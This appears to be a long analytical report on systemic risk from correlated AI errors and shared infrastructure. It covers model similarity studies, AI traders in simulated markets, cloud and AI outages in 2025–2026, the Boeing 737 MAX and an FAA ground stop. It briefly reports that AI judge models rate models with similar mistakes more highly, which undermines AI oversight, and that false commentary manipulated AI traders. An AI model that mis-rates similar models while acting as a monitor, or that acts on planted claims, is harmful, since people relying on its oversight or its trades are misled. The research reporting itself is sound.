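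Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with a different problem. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. An older measure of similarity removes this chance agreement:

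similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models' results match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to include the models' confidence in each option.

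They applied it to 130 models and compared each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The result covers multiple-choice tests, and both studies used models that developers have since replaced with far more capable ones. If the trend has continued, today's models make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

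Goel and colleagues also had models mark one another's written answers without an answer key. One judge, a large model from the Qwen family, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. A hospital that chooses its second model by using the first to rate the candidates could therefore end up with the least useful candidate, the one most likely to repeat the first model's mistakes.

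Greater variety does not by itself justify choosing less accurate models. Two models that are each wrong 5% of the time, with β at 30%, are both wrong on 1.6% of cases. Two fully independent models could each be wrong almost 13% of the time without both being wrong any more often. But they would disagree on more than a fifth of cases, compared with about 7% for the more accurate pair, and somebody would have to settle every disagreement.

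### Where the shared mistakes come from

One source of shared mistakes is missing data. Suppose that 1 patient in 1,000 has a rare condition. A random sample of 1,000 records contains no such patient about 37% of the time, leaving every model trained on that sample without an example to learn from. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) proves that in such situations the only general remedy is more independent data. Training extra models on the same records can help when an error comes from chance in the training process, but not when the records lack the necessary information.

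Developers also train models on other models' outputs. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on the outputs of the same "teacher" model came to share more weaknesses.

Such links are hard for a buyer to trace, but a deployer can measure how often two models err on the same cases in its own records. Suppose a hospital tests two models on 2,000 past cases with known outcomes, and each model errs on 100. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about 5 of the same cases. If both are wrong on 32, the second model will probably miss about a third of the first one's errors, whichever companies made the models. This estimate applies only to cases like those in the sample, so it is of little use for a new kind of emergency.

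### The part of the risk that more models can't remove

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) uses AI traders in a financial market to study how correlated behaviour affects a whole system. The paper divides a trader's action into two parts. The corrective part pushes the price towards the share's true value, as when a trader buys a share that is worth $120 but trades at $100. The rest, such as a reaction to a recent trend or to market gossip, is non-corrective.

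If traders' non-corrective actions are independent, some push the price up and others push it down, so they largely cancel out. If they are correlated, they don't. For N traders, the variance of their average non-corrective action is:

Var(r̄) = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here r̄ is the average non-corrective action, σ² is the variance of a single trader's non-corrective action and ρ is the average correlation between two traders. The first term shrinks as N grows. The second, ρσ², doesn't depend on N, so adding traders can't bring the sum below it. It plays the same role as βp in the voting example.

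To estimate the floor, the researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between price and value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five responses to each scenario and removed the part explained by the gap between price and value. A single model's remaining variance was 0.021, and the floor was 0.010. By the formula, averaging seven such models would reduce the variance to about 0.012, and adding a thousand more could reduce it only to 0.010. If the seven models were independent, averaging them would reduce it to 0.003.

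The correlation was higher between more capable models, as measured by general tests unrelated to trading. Whether two models came from the same provider didn't significantly predict the correlation. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more providers doesn't address the main cause.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can sway the result. A sample this small could easily miss a provider effect the size of the one Kim and colleagues found among hundreds of models. The measure also counts any shared reaction to news or trends as non-corrective, even a sensible one, so it doesn't capture only shared mistakes. Together, the two studies suggest that having different providers is weak evidence that two models make different errors.

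The researchers then simulated a market in one asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Some traders were language models, and the others bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When the models had accurate information, their similarity helped, because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

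In another experiment, every AI trader received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the error in a market of random traders. Random traders did better because they ignored the comments. The share of AI orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% under mixed, harmless commentary to between 42% and 68% under the false commentary, depending on the model.

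This is an example of a common cause, but it is weaker evidence of correlated reasoning than it seems. The comments told the traders to use the lower value, so the models were partly following instructions. If every trader believes that an asset worth $100 is worth $72, the price will tend towards $72 however each of them reasons. Each market also contained copies of only one model, so the experiment couldn't show whether a mix of models would have resisted the false claim better. The researchers didn't give different traders different false claims, which would have separated the harm of false information from the harm of traders all having the same false information.

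The simulations were also limited in that they had only one asset, the researchers ran each condition only three to five times, and the models were older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. Real traders can also check a claim against other sources or stop trading. The result is still a useful warning for services where several models share a feed. If three models advise a grid controller but all read the same faulty sensor, replacing one with a model from another company won't help.

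### The case for using one model everywhere

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends algorithmic monoculture, in which everyone uses the same algorithm to make a certain kind of decision. Critics worry that a job applicant whom the shared algorithm rates poorly will be shut out of every firm, whereas different algorithms would give the applicant several chances.

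Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm can change who is left without a job but not how many people are, because the number of jobs stays the same. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, 10 will remain without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. After one firm hires its favourite candidate, the next firm must choose somebody else, so the candidate who came second at the first firm may well get the next job.

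That argument doesn't apply to outages or missed diagnoses. If one hospital's model misses a patient's sepsis, that doesn't make another patient's sepsis more likely to be noticed. The number of hospitals whose models fail on a given day isn't fixed either, and can range from none to all of them. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that the number of opportunities matters. They point out that every film festival could give its best-actor prize to the same person, so a shared ranking there would probably exclude more people. They leave medicine to future work.

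If 40 hospitals each misrank 5% of patients, the average number of misranked patients is the same whether or not the hospitals share a model. But sharing a model removes the chance that a second hospital will catch the first one's error, and it lets many hospitals fail at once. A shared model also has an advantage, which Hedden and Raghavan mention for hiring. Problems such as discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when one algorithm makes all the decisions.

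Their strongest argument for vital services is that combining models can work better than keeping them separate. In their simulations, firms with separate algorithms hired better candidates than firms that shared one ordinary algorithm. But the best results came when all the firms shared a single score that averaged the separate algorithms' estimates, because each decision could then draw on everything those algorithms had detected.

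The same applies to diagnosis. Suppose three hospitals each use a different model that is wrong 5% of the time. A patient who visits only one hospital still has a 5% chance of a wrong diagnosis. If all three hospitals instead follow the majority of the three models, they become more uniform, and each hospital's error rate falls to 1.9% with β at 30%, or to 0.7% if the models' errors are independent.

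The gain still depends on how different the models' errors are. Hedden and Raghavan assumed in their simulations that separate algorithms make independent errors, which they call implausible for both people and algorithms. They also doubt that combining algorithms is always practical, since somebody has to collect the data and run all of them. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, employers who used language models did best with the latest ones, because the improvement in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

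The objection to uniformity that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that people who share all their information and always choose what has worked best so far may abandon a good option after a few unlucky results. Separate groups are less likely to all give up on it. Hospitals that follow one model's treatment advice could likewise go years without learning that a drug it rarely recommends works better. Deliberate experiments can prevent this, as can doctors who sometimes depart from the advice.

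A combined system also adds a new common cause of failure, because all three hospitals now depend on the program that counts the votes and on the connection to all three models. If that program fails, every hospital loses its triage advice at once, however different the models are.

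## What happens when a provider that many services share goes down or changes?

A shared dependency is a component that many services rely on at once, such as a model, a login system or a cloud region. Its users lose the service when it goes down, and a provider can also withdraw a model or change it without telling them. Two AI models that make different mistakes can still stop working at the same moment if both run on the same company's servers, so a hospital that buys a second triage model as a backup has to check what else the two products depend on.

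### How two suppliers can have one point of failure

A language model's triage score depends on several layers before it reaches a nurse's screen, and two suppliers can share any of them:

| Layer | What it provides | How two suppliers can share it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The answer itself | Both triage products send their cases to the same language model |
| Programming interface and login | The channel for requests, and proof of who is sending them | Both products use the same login service |
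| Cloud region | Servers, storage and databases in one area | Both vendors rent servers in northern Virginia |
| Network | Address lookups and routes between the hospital and the cloud | Both vendors use the same network company |
| Data centre and chips | Processors, power and cooling | One AI company rents processors from the other |

A fault in the underlying infrastructure can make a working model unreachable. On 21 July 2026, unintended maintenance by an infrastructure company disrupted a database used for OpenAI's logins. OpenAI (2026) reports that some people couldn't sign in during two periods of about 20 and 10 minutes, but those already signed in could keep using ChatGPT.

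A longer failure followed two days later. According to OpenAI (2026), an infrastructure provider's maintenance system removed network routes into and out of one region. After the first recovery, the provider's automatic defences against attacks dropped traffic in other regions and caused a second wave of errors. The disruption lasted nearly seven hours in all.

*Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) describes how one fault disabled services from two vendors in June 2025. A settings update with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds, and many Google Cloud services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare's main network stayed up, but one of its storage products relied on outside storage that failed in the Google Cloud outage. Several other Cloudflare products then failed, including Workers AI, which runs AI models for customers. A customer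 with one AI tool on Google Cloud and a backup on Workers AI could have lost both.

Even a small overlap in what two suppliers depend on can greatly increase the time both are down together. Suppose each of a hospital's two AI suppliers is down for 40 hours a year (an invented figure). If the outages are independent, both will be down together for about 40 × 40 / 8,760 hours, or 11 minutes a year. If 10 of each supplier's 40 hours are caused by failures in a cloud region that both use, the hospital will have neither supplier for just over 10 hours a year, about 55 times as long.

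Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that individual firms can neither see a dependency their whole sector shares nor remove it with their own controls. A hospital can still find out whether its own vendors share a dependency by asking both of them which cloud regions and login services they use. But it can't easily learn whether the neighbouring hospitals that would take its diverted ambulances rely on the same ones.

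### The AWS outage of October 2025

The October 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Software finds DynamoDB by looking up its address in an online directory. To keep the directory current, one AWS program writes plans for where traffic should go, and three identical programs carry them out. The three run independently in separate zones so that updates can continue if one fails.

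AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how spare programs that AWS had added for reliability combined to cause a fault in the northern Virginia region late on 19 October, Pacific time. One of the three programs was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, another program installed a much newer plan, which the slow program then overwrote with its old one. The faster program was deleting outdated plans, and it deleted this old plan even though it was now in use. That left DynamoDB's address record empty, and the automation couldn't repair it.

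Engineers restored the record in just over two and a half hours, but AWS needed almost 12 more to return to normal. The system that manages its physical servers depends on DynamoDB to renew a separate record for each one every few minutes, and many of these records had lapsed. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. Once they had cleared the queue, new servers started without working network connections. Automatic health checks then failed on equipment that had no fault, so the software took it out of service.

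Customers' losses depended on what they needed from the region that day. Servers already running stayed up, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies, although the copies fell behind. But for about an hour and a half, customers in every region couldn't use one common type of login to run queries on Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, because the software checked those logins in Virginia.

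AWS's fallback for customer support also failed. The support site switched to another region as planned, and AWS had designed it to bypass an account system if that system stopped responding. But the system kept responding with invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers. AI often fails by giving wrong answers, and a fallback that starts only when a component stops responding does not protect against that.

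SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reports that the outage cut users off from AI services, including ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity.

### The AI outages of 3 September 2026

Less than a year later, several leading AI services failed on the same morning. The Pacific times in the table come from Tauschek's account, and the stated causes come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

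| Service | Began | Ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:26 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 6:30 | About 10:00 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 7:43 | 9:55 | A routing error |
| Gemini (Google) | About 7:45 | About 8:15 | None, as Google listed no incident |

OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, states that all four companies confirmed disruptions that morning, but Tauschek found that Google posted no incident. The entry's summary is AI-generated. The evidence that Google's Gemini was disrupted comes from user complaints and outside monitoring. Tauschek found no public evidence that one failure caused all four disruptions.

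Claude and Grok are the two services most likely to have gone down for the same reason. Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis (ITPro, *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*). The rent is $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" but didn't name them (Engadget, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026).

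The timing also points to a shared cause. Suppose Claude and Grok each have 25 serious outages a year at random times (again an invented figure). A year has 525,600 minutes, and starting within four minutes of each other, before or after, gives an eight-minute window, so the expected number of such pairs is 25 × 25 × 8 / 525,600 a year, or roughly one a century. Real coincidences are more common than that because outages cluster in working hours, when engineers make changes and traffic is heavy. The start times the companies reported also may not be exactly when the faults began. A shared cause is still the better explanation for these two outages, but Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it hasn't confirmed that Memphis was the problem.

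The case for including ChatGPT is much weaker. By the same calculation, an outage within 77 minutes of Claude's would happen by chance about once every five or six years. ITPro reports speculation on social media that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's incident page records the repair but gives no cause. Xinhua reports a routing error, which sounds like an internal fault. Extra traffic could have exposed such a fault, but nobody has shown that it did.

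Overload is a danger even if it didn't cause this outage. Suppose two providers each receive 100 requests a second and can handle 130. If one fails and all its customers switch, the other receives 200 and has to turn away 70. Programs that automatically resend failed requests then add to the next second's load. On 3 February 2026, a faulty configuration change disrupted OpenAI's logins and conversations, and repeated attempts to connect slowed the recovery in one region, according to OpenAI (2026). A backup provider may therefore lack the capacity to take new customers during an outage.

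Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, concludes that businesses with a second AI provider as a fallback gain little from switching when several services fail at once. This is true whether or not the failures have a common cause. The cause still matters for deciding what to do next, because a hospital can choose suppliers that don't share a data centre, but that won't prevent outages that overlap by chance.

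### When a provider has to withdraw a model

Most outages end within a day, but a withdrawal can last for weeks. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days later.

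Technical backups are little use against an order of this kind. A hospital that reached the same model through two clouds would lose it on both. An order could also cover several American providers, so a second American supplier might not help either. A model that the hospital runs on its own computers would be safer, because the provider can't switch it off remotely.

The quickest replacement is usually an older model from the same provider. Engineers may be able to redirect requests to it within minutes, but it may behave differently. Health systems needed very different alert thresholds even for the same Epic sepsis model, so a threshold set for one language model could easily be wrong for another. If a hospital needed two weeks to retest its triage tool with the older model, the replacement would be ready only five days before the original returned.

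It isn't clear how many hospitals or banks relied on the two withdrawn models. Vital services often take months to test and approve a new model, so few of them may use a provider's most advanced ones. A similar order against an older, more widely used model would probably disrupt more services.

### When a model changes without notice

Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses. Users began to complain in early August, but according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company found these complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

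Anthropic attributed the problem entirely to these faults and said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. A deployer that checked only which version of Claude it was using would have missed the problem. Deliberate updates can have the same effect, as when the vendor of the imaginary triage software changed how the software handled missing blood pressure readings.

An AI system can keep running while its output gets worse. Shelby calls this "silent degradation" and considers it the most important difference between AI and older technology in resilience planning. UK financial regulators require firms to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service, and firms often express it as a length of time. Shelby gives the example of a lender whose credit model becomes less accurate as the lender takes on a new kind of customer. The model still scores every application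 on time, so the lender records no disruption, however many bad decisions the model makes.

A deployer can look for such changes by running the same test cases regularly, but it needs many of them. Suppose the error rate of a hospital's triage model rises from 5% to 7%. On 200 test cases, the expected number of errors rises from 10 to 14. Chance often moves the count by 3 or more, so the hospital couldn't be confident that anything had changed. On 2,000 cases, the expected number rises from 100 to 140, while chance typically moves it by about 10, so the change would be easy to detect.

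### How concentrated the supply is

The best current figures come from finance, though they measure reliance on outside suppliers in general rather than on any particular one. According to Wraight's account of the Bank of England's 2026 survey, 53% of highly material AI systems come from third parties. That figure doesn't show whether most of these systems come from the same three companies or from fifty, and the sector would be in a very different position in each case.

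Retail Banker International puts AWS at up to 30% of the global cloud market, Microsoft Azure at about 20% and Google Cloud at 13%. If two firms each picked a provider at random in proportion to these shares, both would choose the same one of these three about 15% of the time (0.30² + 0.20² + 0.13²). Real choices are less random, because hospitals in one region or banks of one type often buy similar software. The shares also cover all cloud computing, so they are only a rough guide to where vital services run their AI.

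A hospital may depend on a chain of large suppliers. Tufts Medicine in Boston was one of the first American health systems to move all its digital systems, including its Epic health records, to AWS, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AWS outage disrupts Tufts Medicine; other health systems unaffected*. An AI tool built into those records stops if either Epic's software or AWS fails. Many hospitals that don't use AWS also depend on Epic, and cloud market shares alone wouldn't show that dependence.

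Shelby reports that in April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified reliance on a few outside suppliers of models and infrastructure as a potential risk to the whole financial system. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reached similar conclusions. In January 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority raised the same concern about consumer finance when it launched a long-term review of AI. These assessments describe how harm could spread but don't estimate how likely it is.

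The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives less prominence to dependence on a few providers. Its chapters on systemic risks cover the labour market and human autonomy, and none is devoted to this dependence. This is partly because the report concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas a cloud region can fail in the same way whether it runs the newest model or a ten-year-old payroll program.

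### Is one large provider safer than many small ones?

A large provider can afford engineers on duty all night, spare equipment and several data centres. A small hospital with its own server may have only one technician, who is not always available. Moving to a large provider could therefore reduce the total time that hospitals spend without their software, even though it makes them lose it at the same time.

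Suppose 40 hospitals each run triage software on their own server, and each server is down for 20 hours a year. Together they lose 800 hospital-hours. If they all move to a shared provider that is down for only 5 hours a year, they lose 200. But a hospital whose own server fails can almost always send ambulances to a neighbour, while a failure at the shared provider leaves all 40 without the software. The shared provider is the worse choice only if an hour without the software does each hospital more than four times as much harm when all 40 lose it at once. That multiple is probably close to one for software that writes discharge letters, but it could be well above four for software that ranks emergency patients on a busy night.

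Large AI providers may not be that reliable. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) summarises an analysis of problems that American users reported on Downdetector, an outage-tracking site. High-disruption days on AI platforms rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. The analysis attributes the rise to rapid growth, cloud failures and complex AI agents. User reports measure downtime imperfectly, because people complain more about a service when they depend on it more. Still, an increase of this size makes it unwise to assume that an AI provider is as dependable as an established cloud company.

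Established companies also have major failures. AWS publishes a summary when a problem broadly and significantly affects customers, and its list includes an earlier failure of a data-streaming service in the same Virginia region. No equivalent list exists for thousands of small hospital servers, whose failures rarely make the news. Public records therefore make large providers look worse by comparison than they are.

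Adding a second supplier keeps some of the advantages of scale but costs more. In the earlier example, a second supplier that shared a cloud region with the first would cut the hospital's time without AI from 40 hours a year to about 10. If the contract and testing cost $200,000 a year, the hospital would pay about $6,700 for each hour of lost service it avoided. That may be worthwhile for emergency triage but hardly for summarising letters, which can wait until the next day.

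A second supplier also makes the system more complex. Tauschek warns against treating models as interchangeable and advises deployers to test the backup on real requests, checking that its answers are in the right format and that it can operate the other software it has to use. Deployers also need to keep its contract and passwords valid and its capacity reserved. The program that switches between suppliers can also fail, or switch when it shouldn't. A hospital that can't afford to maintain all this may be better off with one good supplier and nurses who regularly practise ranking patients by hand.

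### Harm to vital services so far

The AWS outage had the clearest effects on vital services. A digital chief at an English hospital trust said that at least 10 National Health Service (NHS) sites had lost normal use of their Oracle systems, according to Digital Health News' *AWS outage causes disruption to patient care across NHS sites* (2025). Trusts went back to paper records. In Boston, Tufts Medicine had slower systems and late laboratory results, according to MedCity News (2026), but Tufts said that the outage never compromised clinical care.

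Smaller practices had trouble too. AdvancedMD's *AWS Outage Impacting EHR, Patient Portal, eRx & Third-party Vendors* (2025), a health-records company's own log, lists problems with records, electronic prescriptions and video appointments. Engineers had a fix in place about an hour after the first entry. Retail Banker International reports that the outage also affected the British banks Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, and that customers of ANZ in Australia had intermittent problems for much of the day.

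These organisations mostly lost ordinary software such as records and banking apps, so the outage is better evidence about shared clouds than about AI, though AI tools in the same region would have been just as exposed. The outages of September 2026 did hit AI directly, but the OECD's entry describes the harm as people being unable to use the services. Hospitals and banks still use language models largely for work that can wait a few hours.

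A shared supplier can do far more damage than AWS did that day. DW compares the outage with the 2024 failure at the security company CrowdStrike, which crippled systems in hospitals, banks and airports around the world. A faulty update to a widely used AI system could spread in the same way, although neither of these failures began with an AI fault.

The harm to patients from these outages is hard to measure. If a laboratory result arrives late and a patient with sepsis gets worse, the medical record will show sepsis but probably not the cloud outage that delayed the result. To estimate the effect, researchers would have to compare patients at the affected hospitals with similar patients elsewhere on the same day.

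## What have failures with several of these factors looked like?

The best-documented case of all four risk factors acting together is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the jets crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The software that pushed their noses down was conventional automation, not AI, but investigators in several countries studied it closely, and American lawmakers obtained Boeing's internal documents. The American outages of November 2026 are more closely connected to AI, but their causes are much less certain.

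### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with more fuel-efficient engines. The following July, American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing won part of the deal by promising a 737 with new engines instead of the entirely new aircraft it had been considering, which would have taken years longer. It formally launched the 737 MAX the next month. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in its final report (2020) that competition with Airbus had put the programme under pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule.

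The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which made the nose rise more readily in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the tail to push the nose down. Originally, MCAS acted only when one sensor measured a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and another measured high g-forces. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and let the software tilt the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. After that, one wrong angle reading could trigger MCAS, because it used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors on each flight.

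Boeing relied on the pilots to correct any mistake and assumed they would react within about four seconds. The House committee found that one of Boeing's own pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a 2012 simulator test and had judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had triggered MCAS without the other alarms that a faulty angle sensor sets off.

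Simulator sessions for every pilot would have made the MAX more expensive for airlines to adopt. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required the sessions. Notes from a 2013 meeting record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more training. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. Pilots who already flew the 737 took a short computer course that didn't mention MCAS. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA, though a jury later acquitted the chief technical pilot.

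On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted a Lion Air MAX with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the flight to Jakarta that evening, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew switched off the motor that moves the tail. They landed safely, and the aircraft went back into service with the fault undiagnosed. The next morning another crew took off in it. The captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer. The aircraft then dived into the sea with 189 people on board. Indonesia's investigators (2019) listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, the missing information about MCAS, the badly calibrated part and the previous crew's incomplete report.

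Boeing and the FAA then told pilots how to switch off the motor. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that without a software fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019 an angle sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after take-off. The crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

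By 13 March regulators around the world had grounded the MAX. Airlines had 387 of them, making about 8,600 flights a week in total. If an angle sensor failed badly once in 100,000 flights (an invented rate), it would happen on a single aircraft about once every 87 years, but in the fleet about once every 12 weeks. Because every MAX had the same software, each of those failures could set off MCAS. The shared design also meant that airlines lost the use of all their MAX aircraft at once. The American ban lasted 20 months.

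The inquiries support some links between the risk factors and the crashes more firmly than others:

| Risk factor | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to deploy quickly | Shows it for training, suggests it for the single sensor | The Southwest discount gave Boeing a direct reason to avoid simulator sessions. The link between the race with Airbus and the choice of one sensor is an inference |
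| Complexity | Shows it | One wrong reading triggered MCAS, a stall warning and false speed and altitude warnings together |
| Untrained operators | Shows the lack of training, suggests that it contributed to the crashes | Pilots had learned nothing about MCAS before the first crash |
| Shared dependency | Shows it | The same software flew on every MAX and contributed to both crashes |

It is hard to say how far better training would have helped. The crew from Bali saved their aircraft without knowing that MCAS existed, and the Ethiopian crew crashed after Boeing had issued its new instructions. American and French investigators also objected that the official Ethiopian report paid too little attention to how that crew had flown. But reading an instruction does little to prepare pilots to carry it out at low altitude amid several alarms. Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA required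 simulator training, and Boeing changed MCAS to act only once per event and to compare both sensors, which shows that relying on a single sensor had not been technically necessary.

The risk factors also reinforced each other. Competition gave Boeing a reason to avoid training, which gave it a reason to play down MCAS. Regulators who heard little about MCAS were less likely to notice how it could interact with a failed sensor.

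### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

Several large American services failed within a few days in November 2026. The dates and explanations below come mainly from Walker's *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026) and the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

| Date | What failed | Explanation from the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| About 13 November | Microsoft's email, Teams and its AI assistant Copilot | A months-old bug, more traffic and less server capacity |
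| 13 November | Air traffic communications, which led to a nationwide halt to departures | A flood of data on ageing equipment |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase transactions that involved other banks | An internal software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines departures | A technology problem |
| By 17 November | Some internal systems at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Deterioration during scheduled routine maintenance |

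Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week, as Forlini reports.

The halt to departures, which controllers call a ground stop, is the best documented of these failures. American air traffic facilities share a telecommunications network run by the contractor L3Harris. The network connects more than 4,400 facilities, according to L3Harris' *FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure (FTI)*.

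The trouble began on 21 October, when an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install new communications equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). According to ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026), FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House committee that at the next attempt, on 13 November, the new router wouldn't configure properly because the main fibre-optic line had a fault that the technician didn't know about. The technician "forced it through", in Bedford's words, which set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line.

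The flood was roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). It made data unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, which direct aircraft between airports. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. As a precaution, the FAA also switched off the same function on more than 60 similar routers.

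Controllers never completely lost radar or communications, and more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures. FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the stop as a precaution, and it was in effect a fallback that replaced a safety problem with a large delay. The agency counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though it didn't attribute all of them directly to the stop. The disruption affected 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

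The organisations involved disagree about what caused the flood. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blames L3Harris for misconfiguring the router and monitoring the network poorly. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router that years of testing had not revealed and that a recent change from copper to fibre made worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router maker Juniper, says its device worked exactly as configured and didn't fail, according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*.

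In Duffy's account, the ground stop began with a simple error that an ordinary check might have caught. L3Harris's account is closer to the kind of accident Perrow described, in which parts that work separately fail together. Bedford's has elements of both, since a technician pressed on without knowing about a separate fault.

All of them have something at stake. After the outage, Duffy nearly doubled his funding request for the FAA, to $50 billion. L3Harris may face an investigation, because Duffy asked the department's inspector general on 2 December to examine its testing, installation work and monitoring. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Duffy admitted the FAA should have supervised its contractor far better, and that L3Harris welcomed the investigation.

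### Was the FAA's AI system involved?

On the evening of the ground stop, reporters asked whether SMART, an AI system the FAA had recently introduced to give air traffic controllers recommendations, had contributed. Duffy replied that SMART had no connection to STARS or ERAM, two of the main systems controllers use to track aircraft, and could not have affected what happened (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*).

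Duffy gave that answer within hours, before investigators had found the cause, so he based it on how the FAA had connected its systems. The later findings are better evidence. Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reports that investigators had recreated the events at El Dorado by 17 November, though the underlying cause was still unclear. Neither the December testimony nor the contractor's statement describes AI as contributing to the flood.

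SMART's separation from those systems also limits the effects of a failure. SMART could still give a controller bad advice, but it couldn't alter the radar picture that the controller needs to recognise the advice as bad.

### Did hurried security fixes cause the other outages?

Another explanation soon spread for the outages at the banks and the NSA. AI models now find flaws in old software very quickly. Attackers can use similar models to find and exploit the same flaws, so organisations hurry to install fixes, known as patches. Staff have more patches than they can test, and some patches break older systems that depend on the software.

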